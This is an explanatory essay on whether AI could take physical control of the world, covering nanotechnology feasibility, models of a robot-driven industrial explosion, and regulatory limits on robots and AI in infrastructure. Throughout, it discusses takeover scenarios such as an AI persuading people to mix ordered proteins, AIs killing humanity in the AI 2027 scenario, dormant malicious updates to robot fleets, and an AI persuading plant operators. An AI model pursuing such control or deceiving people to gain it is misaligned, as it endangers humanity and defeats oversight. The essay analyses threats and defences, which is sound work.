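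The AI Futures Project responds by citing a satirical paper that uses the same style of argument to prove that no machine can be larger than a human, because nobody can define "larger" precisely. It adds that Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew, and that nobody could predict much about either without knowing that. This is a good answer to the complaint that intelligence is too vague to discuss, but it does not show that intelligence brings power. A better reply is that an AI would start ahead of our ancestors, because most of the knowledge is already in its training data and most of the tools already exist. Getting access to those tools might take far less time than inventing them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that people can refuse access.

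The two sides also disagree about persuasion, which matters for an AI that works through people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests, because luck and human stubbornness limit what anyone can achieve. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. Carefully selected forecasters beat the previous best, and teams and better tools then improved on their results.

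### Mathematics and robots

AI can improve quickly when a computer can check its answers, as it has in mathematics. When the research organisation Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a revised version, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Robots have also improved quickly, but two months later the best model in XDOF's tests with real robot arms still failed more than half the time.

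The two percentages can't be used to measure how much harder robotics is, because each depends on which tasks the designers chose. Epoch AI could have kept the mathematics scores low by including only famous unsolved problems, and XDOF could have raised the robot scores by using easier objects. The tasks also differ in how hard they are for people, since few mathematicians could solve many Tier 4 problems, while nearly any adult can unfold a T-shirt. A mathematician needs to solve a problem only once, because the solution can be copied, but a robot has to succeed with every shirt.

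Practice takes longer with a robot than on a computer, which can check a numerical answer in a fraction of a second. If each attempt with a robot takes three minutes, one robot can make 480 attempts a day and would need nearly six years to make a million. A thousand robots could do it in about two days, if their owner could afford them and had some way to return the objects they handle, such as T-shirts, to their starting positions after each attempt.

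Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI became good at programming because the text of a program is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of each step. AI companies cannot simulate what is missing, because they could not tell whether their simulated customers, voters or enemies behaved like real ones. Reed therefore expects AI to become superhuman in most fields only after companies have put it to work in them. If this is right, AI would gain access to a great deal of machinery before it became superintelligent, and people would have time to see what it did with that access.

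General language models have succeeded on robot benchmarks, which counts against the strictest version of this view. Some of what they learned elsewhere evidently helps them control a robot arm, but it is unclear how much, because their training may also have included data from robots.

### Molecular machines

A factory too small to see is the hardest case for the view that thought can replace experiment. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that build molecules by moving their parts into exact positions, a technique called mechanosynthesis. A factory of such machines could in theory copy itself using common materials. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI orders proteins from a commercial laboratory by email and persuades someone to mix them. The proteins form a crude first factory, which then builds a better one.

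Yudkowsky and Soares defend the idea in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. Their first argument is that nature already has microscopic factories. Algae run on sunlight, and their numbers can double in less than a day. All living cells contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions, and proteins can help make harder materials such as bone. An AI could start with ribosomes and use them to make the tools for something better. Yudkowsky and Soares also think evolution has left a lot of room for improvement, because an engineer can make several changes at once, while evolution can't easily produce a design that requires this if each change is useless by itself.

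Their best guess is that building such machines is "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that the testing should not take very long. They say an AI could defeat humanity without the technology, so their book's argument does not depend on it.

Algae are good evidence that tiny self-copying machines are possible, but much weaker evidence that anyone could design new ones with few experiments, because evolution needed billions of years of trials in the real world. Chemists have also doubted that Drexler's version would work at all. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in the early 2000s that the "fingers" of a molecular arm, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction happens and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that ribosomes do precise chemistry without any fingers. Smalley replied that such biological machinery depends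 on water, and that chemistry in water cannot make many of the strong materials Drexler had in mind.

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, describes what happened when researchers tried to put Drexler's ideas into practice. (The author is a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym.) In the early 2000s a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration planned to have working factories on the market by 2030. As a first step, its members designed a tool to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In their simulation, the atoms bonded to the surface readily, but they tended to come away again when the tool pulled back, because that took less energy than leaving them behind. With a tip made of germanium, the placement failed four times out of five. A later, more advanced simulation found that the same tip worked every time, which titotal doubts.

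So two simulations gave opposite answers about a single step. Only an experiment could show which was right, and no one ran it. Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham led the only experimental team in the collaboration, and after ten months with diamond it had just a few blurred images of the surface. Whenever the microscope's tip lost its shape, the researchers had to move it to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. They switched to silicon, which was much easier, and managed to operate a tiny mechanical switch on its surface. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster might have given up on diamond in the first week, but it would have had the same trouble with the tip.

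More computing power would help less than one might expect. The exact equations for electrons are too hard to solve except in the smallest systems, so physicists use approximations. Simulating ten times as many electrons takes about 1,000 times as long with one common method, and about 10,000 times as long with a more accurate one. If the more accurate method took 100 minutes for a small piece of crystal, a piece ten times larger would take nearly two years on the same computer. An AI might discover better approximations, but it would need measurements to find out where they went wrong.

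Those measurements might also reveal the AI's plan. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* points out that most of what an AI would have to learn is very specific to nanomachines, so it could not learn this from unrelated research that looked harmless.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, objected in a discussion below titotal's essay that slow progress by human scientists is irrelevant. He guessed that a million superintelligences, with an obedient country to carry out their instructions, would have a 50 per cent chance of building some very powerful kind of nanofactory within a few years, and about a 5 per cent chance of building one made of diamond-like material. titotal answered that people in a laboratory work at human speed, and that building a laboratory without people would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought one or two years might be enough.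 titotal also expected someone in the obedient country to warn the rest of the world.

Both nevertheless thought it about 95 per cent likely or more that self-copying machines more impressive than bacteria are possible in principle. They disagreed mainly about how many experiments it would take to build them and how fast those experiments could go. Their numbers are guesses, as both said. Forecasts in this field have also been poor. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that almost nobody has worked out how long AI systems with specified abilities, numbers and equipment would take to develop a specific technology like this. It proposes that more researchers try, beginning with AIs that only match the best human experts, since a superintelligence could build anything these AIs could.

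### Building and destroying

Building something complicated usually requires every step to work. Making a chip takes more than 1,000 steps, and someone who wants to ruin it needs to spoil only one. An attacker can also accept a failure rate that would bankrupt a manufacturer.

An attacker also doesn't have to win over customers, managers or regulators. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. The fact that electric motors disappointed for forty years is therefore little reassurance about mass harm. But the physical obstacles remain. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that someone attempting a biological attack would still have to obtain materials, gain access to special equipment and apply tacit knowledge. They want governments to make these steps harder, for instance by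 screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Lasting control is closer to building than to destroying, because an AI that ruled people would have to keep power stations, food supplies and its own computers running for as long as it ruled. It could rely on existing machinery and workers at first, but only if it left most of both unharmed.

Causing extinction is like building something, in that nearly everything has to work. An AI could not fully test whether its plan would reach everyone, because a realistic test would kill people and raise the alarm. It might combine two pathogens like the one in RAND's example. If each left one person in 10,000 alive, and the survivors of one were no more likely than anyone else to survive the other, only about 80 people in the world would be left. But an island remote enough to escape the first pathogen would probably escape the second as well, so there would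 be many more survivors than that.

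## How fast could industry grow if machines built the machines?

An AI that meant to do without people would need far more robots, power stations and chip factories than exist today. How long they would take to build depends largely on whether people or robots build them. Industry grows slowly now partly because new factories need more human workers, and factories can't produce them. If robots could do the work, factories could make the robots needed to build and run more factories, so growth would compound.

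People usually describe the speed of such an industrial explosion by its doubling time, the time it takes a stock of robots, or output, to double. Output that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. If it doubled every year instead, it would be about a thousand times larger after ten years.

### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect three stages of industrial growth in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. First, AI would direct human workers. Robots would then replace the workers, until factories could build more factories without human help. In the last stage, molecular machines would take over production because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

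AI could direct human workers without any new robots, and Davidson and Hadshar think this might raise physical output about tenfold. They assume that AI makes the average worker twice as productive, that better organisation triples what firms produce, and that the number of manual workers doubles as AI takes over office jobs. Multiplying these factors gives 12, which they round down to 10.

The estimate for workers comes from studies in which the best people in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. The estimate for organisation comes from top firms, which are about three times as productive as the average firm. These gains probably overlap, because a firm may do well partly by employing the best workers. Extra workers would also add little at a refinery or chip factory that already runs day and night. A tenfold gain therefore looks high, but even a doubling would give an AI much more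 industry to work with before robots were ready.

### Two routes to a doubling time of about a year

For the robot stage, Davidson and Hadshar first ask how long a factory takes to produce goods worth as much as itself:

doubling time ≈ value of the buildings and equipment ÷ value they add each year

They cite 2022 figures for American manufacturing from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts. The note gives $5.4 billion of physical capital and $2.6 billion of value added, but both must be trillions. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of technical posts, uses the Bureau's data to put all private plant and equipment in the country at about $27 trillion. A fifth of that is a plausible share for manufacturing, but $5.4 billion would be only a five-thousandth. The error doesn't change the answer, because dividing capital by value added gives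 about 2.1 years in either unit.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. It ignores the cost of labour, which is roughly half the cost of making capital goods, but they expect running factories day and night to more than make up for that. They also think superhuman management could cut the time by a factor of two to four, which brings the estimate to a year or less. The management speedup is a guess, and without it the estimate would stay much closer to two years.

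Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. If the robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, its work is worth $240,000 a year, and it pays for itself in five months. But the robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, and to double the number of robots in five months, manufacturers would have to build new factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one year because AI would also make robots cheaper to produce.

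The two routes give similar results partly because both rely on today's prices and similar guesses about AI. Davidson and Hadshar trust the second route less, and at one point they describe the likely initial doubling time as "a few years".

### Experience curves

The doubling time might shrink as manufacturers gained experience. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total production to date doubles, a pattern called an experience curve. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Forethought collected estimates of how many of these production doublings it takes to halve the cost.

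| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Hardware industries | 1 to 2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |

The only figure for robots is one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not provide its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a range of one to five.

Suppose the time it takes the number of robots to double halves after every three doublings. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the three after that three months each. If this continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so growth has to slow at some point. Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for a limit. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But rats get their materials ready-made, as food, while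 a robot factory needs mines and smelters.

Energy may impose a limit sooner. Current solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, a point one reader raised in a discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*. Another replied that no law of physics requires the process to take that long, since duckweed, a small floating plant, also runs on sunlight and can double in a few days.

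### How input-output analysis works

A ratio for all of manufacturing could hide a shortage of one essential product, so Binder uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The column for aluminium, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into each dollar's worth of the metal. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

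Other tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. A steelworks uses up ore every day but keeps its furnace for decades. To double its output, it needs twice as much ore each year and a second furnace.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. With a single product, each unit of output has three uses:

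1 = a + d + g × b

Here a is the share that industry uses up as materials, and d is the share that replaces worn-out equipment. The growth rate is g, and b is the stock of equipment needed for each unit of yearly output, so g × b is the new equipment that growth requires. Rearranging gives the maximum growth rate:

g = (1 − a − d) ÷ b

In a hypothetical economy, a stock of 80 machines makes 100 new ones a year. The economy breaks up 50 machines a year for materials and uses 10 to replace worn-out ones. It can add the other 40 to its stock, so the growth rate, g, is 40 ÷ 80, or 50 per cent a year. With continuous growth, the stock doubles in 0.693 ÷ g, or about 1.4 years. If people took half of those 40 machines for their own use, doubling would take about 2.8 years.

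With many industries, a, d and b become tables, and a list, v, gives the size of each industry:

v = A v + D v + g B v

A computer searches for the mix of industries that lets them all grow at the same rate, as fast as the economy can sustain. The mix matters because an economy of restaurants and hairdressers can't build robots, however much it invests. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1 per cent of output, its share in the United States today, to 17 per cent, and construction rises from about 5 to nearly 20 per cent.

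Construction takes time, and a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* analyses the delay in an economy with one product. If r is the growth rate without any delay and new equipment starts work L years after it leaves the factory, then:

g = r × e^(−g × L)

In the example, r is 50 per cent. A one-year wait for buildings reduces growth to about 35 per cent and lengthens the doubling time from 1.4 to 2 years. The same wait reduces growth by a larger share when the economy would otherwise grow faster. If the machines were twice as productive, the doubling time would fall to 0.7 years without the wait, but only to 1.2 years with it.

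### Binder's results

Binder applied the method to 2017 data on about 400 American industries. The data describe factories designed for human workers, and Binder assumed full automation but no other new technology. The table gives doubling times in years, calculated from the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each row adds an assumption to the ones above it.

| Assumption | Factories used as much as now | Factories run around the clock, as in wartime |
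|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Buildings take six months to become useful | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The doubling time stays below two years until people start to consume part of the output. How much they consume would depend on politics as much as economics. Binder expects rivalry to keep consumption down. If two equal countries could both grow this fast, but one reinvested all its output and the other only half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

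Binder also made a rougher calculation for other rich countries, assuming free labour. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data looked unreliable, the doubling times ranged from 1.0 years in Finland and France to 1.8 in Germany. The result therefore isn't peculiar to American industry.

Raw materials would slow growth but not stop it. Iron is plentiful, and aluminium could replace copper for most electrical uses. Oil is the main difficulty, because building four times as much industry by present methods would use up most of the remaining reserves. An economy that switched to solar or nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double.

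Growth could also be faster than in the table. Factories without people would not need offices, and cheap robot labour might make some old methods attractive again. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery for each tonne of steel. With changes like these, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. This estimate is much less certain, partly because it combines production methods from different decades.

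A doubling time of about a year applies to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. The United States would first have to build that industry, and the machine tools it would need are scarce. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Growth would be slow at first because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Meanwhile, investors competing for machinery and builders would push up prices, and more people might work in factories than before.

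### Does a robot pay for itself in six weeks?

Binder expects investors to rush in because a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour could earn back its price in six weeks. This assumes that the robot does paid work for all 168 hours of the week. At 40 hours a week, it would take 25 weeks.

| Price of the robot | Payback at 168 hours a week | Payback at 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
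| $30,000 | 6 weeks | 25 weeks |
| $100,000 | 20 weeks | 83 weeks |

Even at a third of human speed, the cheaper model would pay for itself in about 18 weeks if it ran all week. Almost any business would accept even 83 weeks, so businesses would still have reason to buy robots under all these assumptions. But the number of robots couldn't necessarily double as quickly as they pay for themselves. Their owner may have the money for a second robot after six weeks, but somebody still needs a factory to make it. Wages would probably also fall as robots became common, so later robots would bring in less money.

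The price of robots and chips affects growth more than Binder's essay suggests. The essay plays down even a tenfold rise, but in *The AI Industrial Explosion* such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at current levels of factory use. Industry would still grow far faster than it does today.

### One task in twenty

Even a few tasks that robots can't do might hold back the rest. Binder argues that this would happen late. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it too, so production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. Binder expects that somebody would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

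Lee's mines and telephone poles are a problem for this argument, because the freed workers have to be in the right places. Suppose half of them can and will move, and those who do spend three-quarters of their time waiting for a robot to need help. Production could then grow by a factor of 2.5 (20 × 0.5 × 0.25) before it ran short of people. That is little more than one doubling, which leaves much less time to automate what remains.

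A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a third of the labour needed to build more industry requires movement and skilled hands, and that more than half is either unnecessary or possible to do remotely. Half of the hands-on work is in factories. The other half, about a sixth of all the labour, is outdoor work, maintenance and repair, which includes most of Lee's examples. Binder guesses that today's robot bodies could do all but a few per cent of tasks if human-level AI controlled them. The hardest tasks are threading floppy cables and working by touch where nobody can see, such as plugging in a connector behind a panel.

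Binder proposes designing new equipment so that robots can replace faulty parts. That won't help much with old mines and cable routes. But after three doublings, at least seven-eighths of all industry would be new, so Lee's objection is strongest at the beginning. AI could also guide the remaining workers through unfamiliar jobs, as in the first of Davidson and Hadshar's stages.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, make a similar objection for the economy as a whole, arguing that "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly, restrain explosive growth. This resembles the speed-up formula for research, in which the slowest part sets the limit. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* agrees that bottlenecks matter, but finds that AI could overcome them by automating new tasks fast enough. Even then, explosive growth might take decades to become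 visible.

These economists are mostly concerned with the value of everything people buy, including haircuts and childcare. Binder measures physical output, such as steel and machinery, which could grow tenfold while childcare stayed as slow and expensive as ever. Physical output is the better measure of how soon an AI could have the machines it needs.

### Possible or likely?

A reader who reposted Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder largely agrees. The calculation assumes an AI that can do almost any remote job as well as a person at a competitive cost, and Binder wrote in August 2026 that existing systems were not close to that. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. Binder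 thinks they are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

The supply of advanced chips might also grow too slowly. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought chips could become the main bottleneck, because they are very complex to make and new factories take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, though a shortage within a broader industry might not show up in the model. Cost is a poor guide to how much a shortage would matter, because if only one company can make an essential lithography machine, everyone else has to wait for it, however little they spend on it. But robots may be able to run on older kinds of chips, which would be easier to make in large numbers.

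Another reader asked who would buy all the goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Consumer demand would limit growth in an economy that served only consumers. But governments could keep buying weapons, and factory owners could keep buying machines to outgrow their rivals. An AI that controlled the factories could keep expanding them without customers.

The most direct evidence against a fast explosion is how slowly robots have multiplied so far. Forethought says the world's robots most recently took six years to double, or about 12 per cent growth a year. The International Federation of Robotics counted a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, up 9 per cent (*117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application*, 2026). At 12 per cent a year, it would take about 26 years to get from 5 million to 100 million, the lower end of Lee's estimate of how many robots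 an AI would need. If the number doubled every year, it would take a little over four.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding has used the 12 per cent figure to argue that machines will continue to take over tasks from people gradually. He points out that they have been doing so for decades while economic growth has slowed. He doubts that growth will suddenly take off at some critical point, because machines already do so much of the work.

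His argument is strong if robots improve task by task and companies buy them at the same pace, but weaker if a new kind of robot can do most jobs. Sales of arms that repeat one movement are weak evidence of demand for a machine that can replace almost any worker. UBTech's sales of full-size humanoids rose about twentyfold in a year, though from a tiny base. Decades of partial automation are also a poor test of what would happen once machines could do all the work, because machines can't multiply on their own while people still have to do some of it.

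### A faster build-out

Industry grows much sooner in *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Superintelligent AIs take charge of converting car factories, which about a year later are making roughly a million robots a month. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030, once the robot economy no longer needs people.

Making a million robots a month would take 1,200 factories like UBTech's in Liuzhou, each making 10,000 a year. Finding enough material would be easier than getting enough precise gears, motors and hands, or knowing what to build. If each robot weighed 60 kilograms, a year's production would weigh about 720,000 tonnes, roughly half a per cent of the weight of the cars the world makes in a year.

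The scenario is faster than Binder's model mainly because it assumes superintelligence, which could design better robots and plan the conversion of the factories. The AI in Binder's model only matches people and uses existing methods. The two differ more about the rest of the economy than about the number of robots, since Binder also expects tens of millions of robots within a few years. Electricity grows slowly in Binder's model, but 12 million robots drawing a kilowatt each would need only 12 gigawatts, about the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors.

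Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* criticises stories like this for assuming that a superintelligent AI would "solve robotics" and not specifying which problems it would have to solve. *AI 2027* is therefore more useful for illustrating how quickly factories might convert than as evidence that they would have a good robot to make.

### Why the speed matters

A fast industrial explosion could upset the balance of power between countries. Binder notes that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output, and its output grows as Binder expects electricity to grow, doubling in four years and again in the next two. If everyone else kept growing at 3 per cent a year, after just under six years that country would be producing more than the rest of the world combined.

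*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, suggests that a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's could have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. The 30 years may be the time an economy takes to double if it grows at a little over 2 per cent a year. But making twice as many of today's drones would not give a country the drones of 2056. It would also need to put its extra output into research.

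They also discuss whether an authoritarian state might lose the race to build human-level AI and still win the industrial race. Such a government could clear land for factories without public consent. It could also speed growth by holding down consumption, since consumption roughly doubles the time industry takes to double in size in Binder's model. Binder warns that a government with automated factories and weapons would no longer need people as taxpayers or soldiers, and could ignore them as the rulers of some oil-rich states do.

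A government that feared falling behind would have a strong reason to let AI run its factories and weapons. An AI that wanted to take over might then not need to build machines in secret, because governments and companies would be building them openly and putting it in charge of them.

The faster this happened, the less time people would have to notice a problem and respond. Suppose factories that run themselves produce an eighth as much as all other industry. If their output doubles every year while the rest stays the same, they will match it in three years. If their output doubles every six years, as the number of robots did most recently, it will take 18 years. People could use the extra 15 years to test the AI systems and replace any they did not trust, while people still did most of the work.

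## Would limits on machines reduce the risk?

An inspector can see and count robots far more easily than copies of a program. If physical control is the decisive step towards a catastrophe, governments might prevent one by limiting machines, even if nobody learns how to make AI trustworthy. Existing rules for machinery are mostly meant to prevent accidents, so these limits would have to go further.

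### RAND's pyramid

Vermeer and colleagues arrange the possible measures as a pyramid, with safe design at the bottom, security in the middle and law at the top.

A safely designed robot should cope with damage and software faults. If it can no longer work, it should move somewhere harmless, such as the corner of a room or the side of a road, and wait. A failing drone may have to crash, in which case its first priority should be to avoid people and its second to avoid critical infrastructure.

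Design also determines what a robot could do if somebody hijacked it. Vermeer and colleagues borrow a principle from cybersecurity called "least functionality", which means giving a machine only the abilities its job requires. A robot that never needs to pick anything up would have no hands, and its motors and computer would be no more powerful than necessary. A manufacturer that wanted to add an ability would have to justify it to a regulator. The principle favours specialised robots over general ones.

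One security proposal is for robots to accept new software only while plugged into an authorised charging station, and to ignore wireless signals from anyone except authorised controllers. These rules would make it harder to take over a fleet by radio, but they would do less against an attacker who corrupted the manufacturer's own update. If every robot charged once a day, the whole fleet could have the malicious software within a day. The manufacturer could first install each update on one robot in a hundred and watch those robots for a week, but the malicious software might be designed to stay dormant for longer.

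The legal measures include liability for manufacturers, compulsory standards and bans. For example, governments could ban weapons on civilian robots, or fully automated operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials. Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing to run AGI. They suggest banning such robots in some sensitive places and regulating them carefully elsewhere. They would ban armed, generally capable robots run by AGI from all civilian use.

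The limit on onboard computing looks less effective now than it did in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since steered robot arms, and a large model like this can run in a data centre far from the robot. A robot with a very simple computer could therefore be highly capable while connected, so the limit would work only if the robot's connections were also strictly controlled. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest keeping AGI out of robot controllers and using narrower AI instead. That would mean giving up more today, because general models now lead several robot benchmarks.

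They find few, if any, comprehensive limits without an economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous. A robot that can climb stairs, open doors and use ordinary tools could look after an elderly person, but it could also plant a bomb. Limits would also be hard to enforce, because rogue manufacturers could ignore them and honest ones might design around them. If the law restricted robots with two hands, for instance, companies might sell robots with one hand and a clamp.

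Vermeer and colleagues want governments to set up dedicated regulators soon, as they did for aviation, while robot designs are still cheap to change. They also want the United States to consider protecting its robot makers from Chinese competition. They suggest that foreign manufacturers might have to meet the same standards before selling robots in the United States, because the two aims conflict if strict rules raise costs only for American companies.

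### Cages, brakes and balance

Engineers can fence off everywhere a conventional industrial arm might reach and have the power cut if anyone opens the gate. This doesn't work for a robot that shares a kitchen with people and plans its own way of cleaning up a spill. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, gives the example of pouring from a kettle. The same movement is safe over a mug but dangerous over a child's hand, so engineers cannot make the robot safe just by forbidding certain movements.

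Barez proposes safeguards that work even when the AI is wrong. A robot's arms would be unable to enter a zone around each person, and a physical emergency brake would stop the robot if its AI failed. These safeguards apply the principle behind a chemical plant's safety instrumented system to robots. They should work well against collisions if the sensors can detect people, but they would not stop a robot from putting the wrong medicine in a glass while moving normally.

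Humanoid robots are also more complicated to stop. Cutting the power stops an arm bolted to the floor, but a walking robot needs power to stay upright. A 60-kilogram robot that falls over releases roughly 500 joules, about as much energy as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from ten metres. A walking robot may therefore have to crouch or sit before it switches off, which takes time and relies on software that may be part of the reason it needs to be stopped.

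Perlo and colleagues describe two international standards that address some of these issues, ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for service robots. In 2025 an ISO committee began drafting another, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, including those with legs. Such standards are usually voluntary. Perlo and colleagues want governments to require certification before robots run by advanced AI go into public use. They doubt that existing laboratories, which test things like materials and locking mechanisms, could assess these systems.

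### What European law requires

The European Union has some of the most detailed rules, but most of those that matter here have not yet taken effect.

| Date | Rules | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must keep to a defined task and space, record safety decisions and remain correctable |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act, critical infrastructure | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity for AI safety components |
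| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | Protection consistent with the AI Act for high-risk AI in machinery |

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks. Manufacturers must keep records of safety decisions by self-evolving systems for a year. An outside body must assess safety components that use self-evolving machine learning, according to a summary by the European Parliament.

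The certification company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term clearly covers a robot that keeps learning after it is sold. It is less clear whether the term covers a robot that plans new movements for every job using a model that never changes. The compulsory outside assessment applies only to learning systems that perform a safety function, so a humanoid with an AI planner and a separate, conventional brake might avoid it. This gives manufacturers a reason to separate safety from the AI, as Barez recommends, but it may leave them to assess the planner themselves.

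The AI Act would originally have applied its high-risk rules directly to AI safety components in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must cover risk management, data, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents (Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, 2026). In principle, manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body.

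In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, two trade union officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), object that this leaves workers without firm guarantees until 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, does not brake and keeps no record of why. But the AI Act's high-risk rules for other regulated products also start on 2 August 2028, so the move need not delay protection. Their concern about the content of the new rules is stronger, because nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will carry over the safeguards.

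Manufacturers can use AI Act standards in the meantime, but few exist. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

Industry has also asked for more time. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* describes how four manufacturers' associations first sought a delay of at least two years for the Machinery Regulation's AI provisions, then dropped that request. They still wanted to postpone the cybersecurity requirements until December 2027. Few people oppose rules against hacking in principle, but the associations estimated that compliance would cost over a million euros for each basic machine design.

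### AI in power stations and waterworks

The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk. The category covers water, gas, heating and electricity supply, road traffic, and critical digital infrastructure. It does not include chemical plants or chip factories as such, though the machinery rules may apply to equipment inside them.

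It can be hard to tell which AI systems count as safety components. Under the definition as amended in 2026, a component qualifies if it has a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. A system meant only to improve performance or automate work has no safety function. An AI that adjusts a power station's valves to save fuel would therefore qualify only if its failure were dangerous. The owner might argue that other safeguards would contain any failure. That would be reasonable unless an attacker had disabled those safeguards too.

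In December 2025, US and Australian cyber agencies and partners in several allied countries published joint guidance on AI in industrial control systems. They advised operators to understand the risks, use AI only where its benefits justify them, and test it before using it in a live plant. They also advised operators to keep a person responsible for decisions and be able to run the plant without the AI. Where possible, they said, a plant should send data out to the AI without opening a connection that could carry commands back in. The agencies also warned against letting large language models make safety decisions.

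An AI that receives data but can't send commands can't physically control the plant, so this design would prevent a takeover more reliably than a rule about how the AI should behave. But the guidance is voluntary, and plants that follow it give up the savings from letting AI move the valves. The AI could also still persuade an operator to make a dangerous change.

### Keeping AI dependent on people

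Governments could take a more ambitious approach, based on the dependence argument, and restrict general-purpose robots so that AI continues to need people. Unlike RAND's proposals, this would guard against robots that work perfectly and haven't been hijacked.

One argument for limits on machines is that robots take time to build and are hard to hide. Making a million humanoids in secret within two years would take ten factories like UBTech's in Liuzhou, running day and night. The factories would need electricity, as well as deliveries of motors and a great many gears.

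A limit on the number of robots would not be enough, however, because production could grow quickly once somebody broke the agreement. The time left would be roughly:

time to reach the number needed = (robots needed − robots already allowed) ÷ robots produced per year

Suppose an AI needs 5 million general-purpose robots and the law allows 1 million. If the world's factories can make 500,000 a year, making the other 4 million would take eight years. If car factories could switch to making robots and produce a million a month, as in *AI 2027*, it would take four months. Inspectors would therefore have to watch factories that could make robots, as well as those already making them.

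The number of robots an AI would need is also uncertain. A limit of a few million would leave a wide margin if Lee is right that the number is at least 100 million, but it could be useless if Cotra is right that millions might be enough.

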